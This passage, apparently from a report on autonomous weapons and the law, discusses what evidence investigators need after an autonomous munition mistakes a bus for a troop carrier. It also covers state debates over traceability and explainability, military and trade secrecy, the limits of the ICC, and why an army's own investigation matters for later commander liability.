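A prosecutor would need to know which version of the software the munition carried, the score at which it flagged a target, the area it searched and what the commander knew about traffic on the road. The munition destroys its own memory when it explodes. If the enemy was jamming the link, the munition's last image may never have reached the operator. The supplier may also have updated the classifier before anyone asks about it. Armies can preserve much of this evidence by saving the settings at launch and sending images back whenever the link allows.

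Pakistan told the expert group that investigators cannot establish accountability afterwards unless a system is traceable and explainable. Earlier in the same meeting, Russia had objected that it was unclear what these terms meant and how they would work in practice. Chile later regretted that the revised draft no longer treated explainability as equal to traceability. That change matters less in a case against the commander, where a court mainly needs records of what people knew and ordered, than in a family's suit against the supplier. The family needs to show why the classifier mistook a bus for a troop carrier, and they cannot learn that from a log of its outputs.

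The army under suspicion holds most of this evidence. Governments can withhold it as a military secret, and the supplier can protect its software as a trade secret. The bus passengers' families may not even learn that the weapon was autonomous. As with the secret weapons reviews, a state could let an independent judge or inspector see the records without publishing them.

Outside investigators are unlikely to fill the gap. The United States, Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye do not belong to the ICC, although the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court also concentrates on the gravest cases. Its prosecutor declined to pursue Israel's 2010 raid on an aid flotilla, in which ten people died, because the potential cases were not grave enough. The prosecutor might decline to pursue an attack on a single bus for the same reason.

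The army's own investigation is therefore usually the most important one, even if it ends without a trial. If investigators establish that the classifier confuses buses with troop carriers and the army tells every unit, any commander who later launches the weapon over a road with buses will know the risk. If it then hits a bus, prosecutors could show that the commander was reckless, whereas the first strike might have been only an unexpected error.
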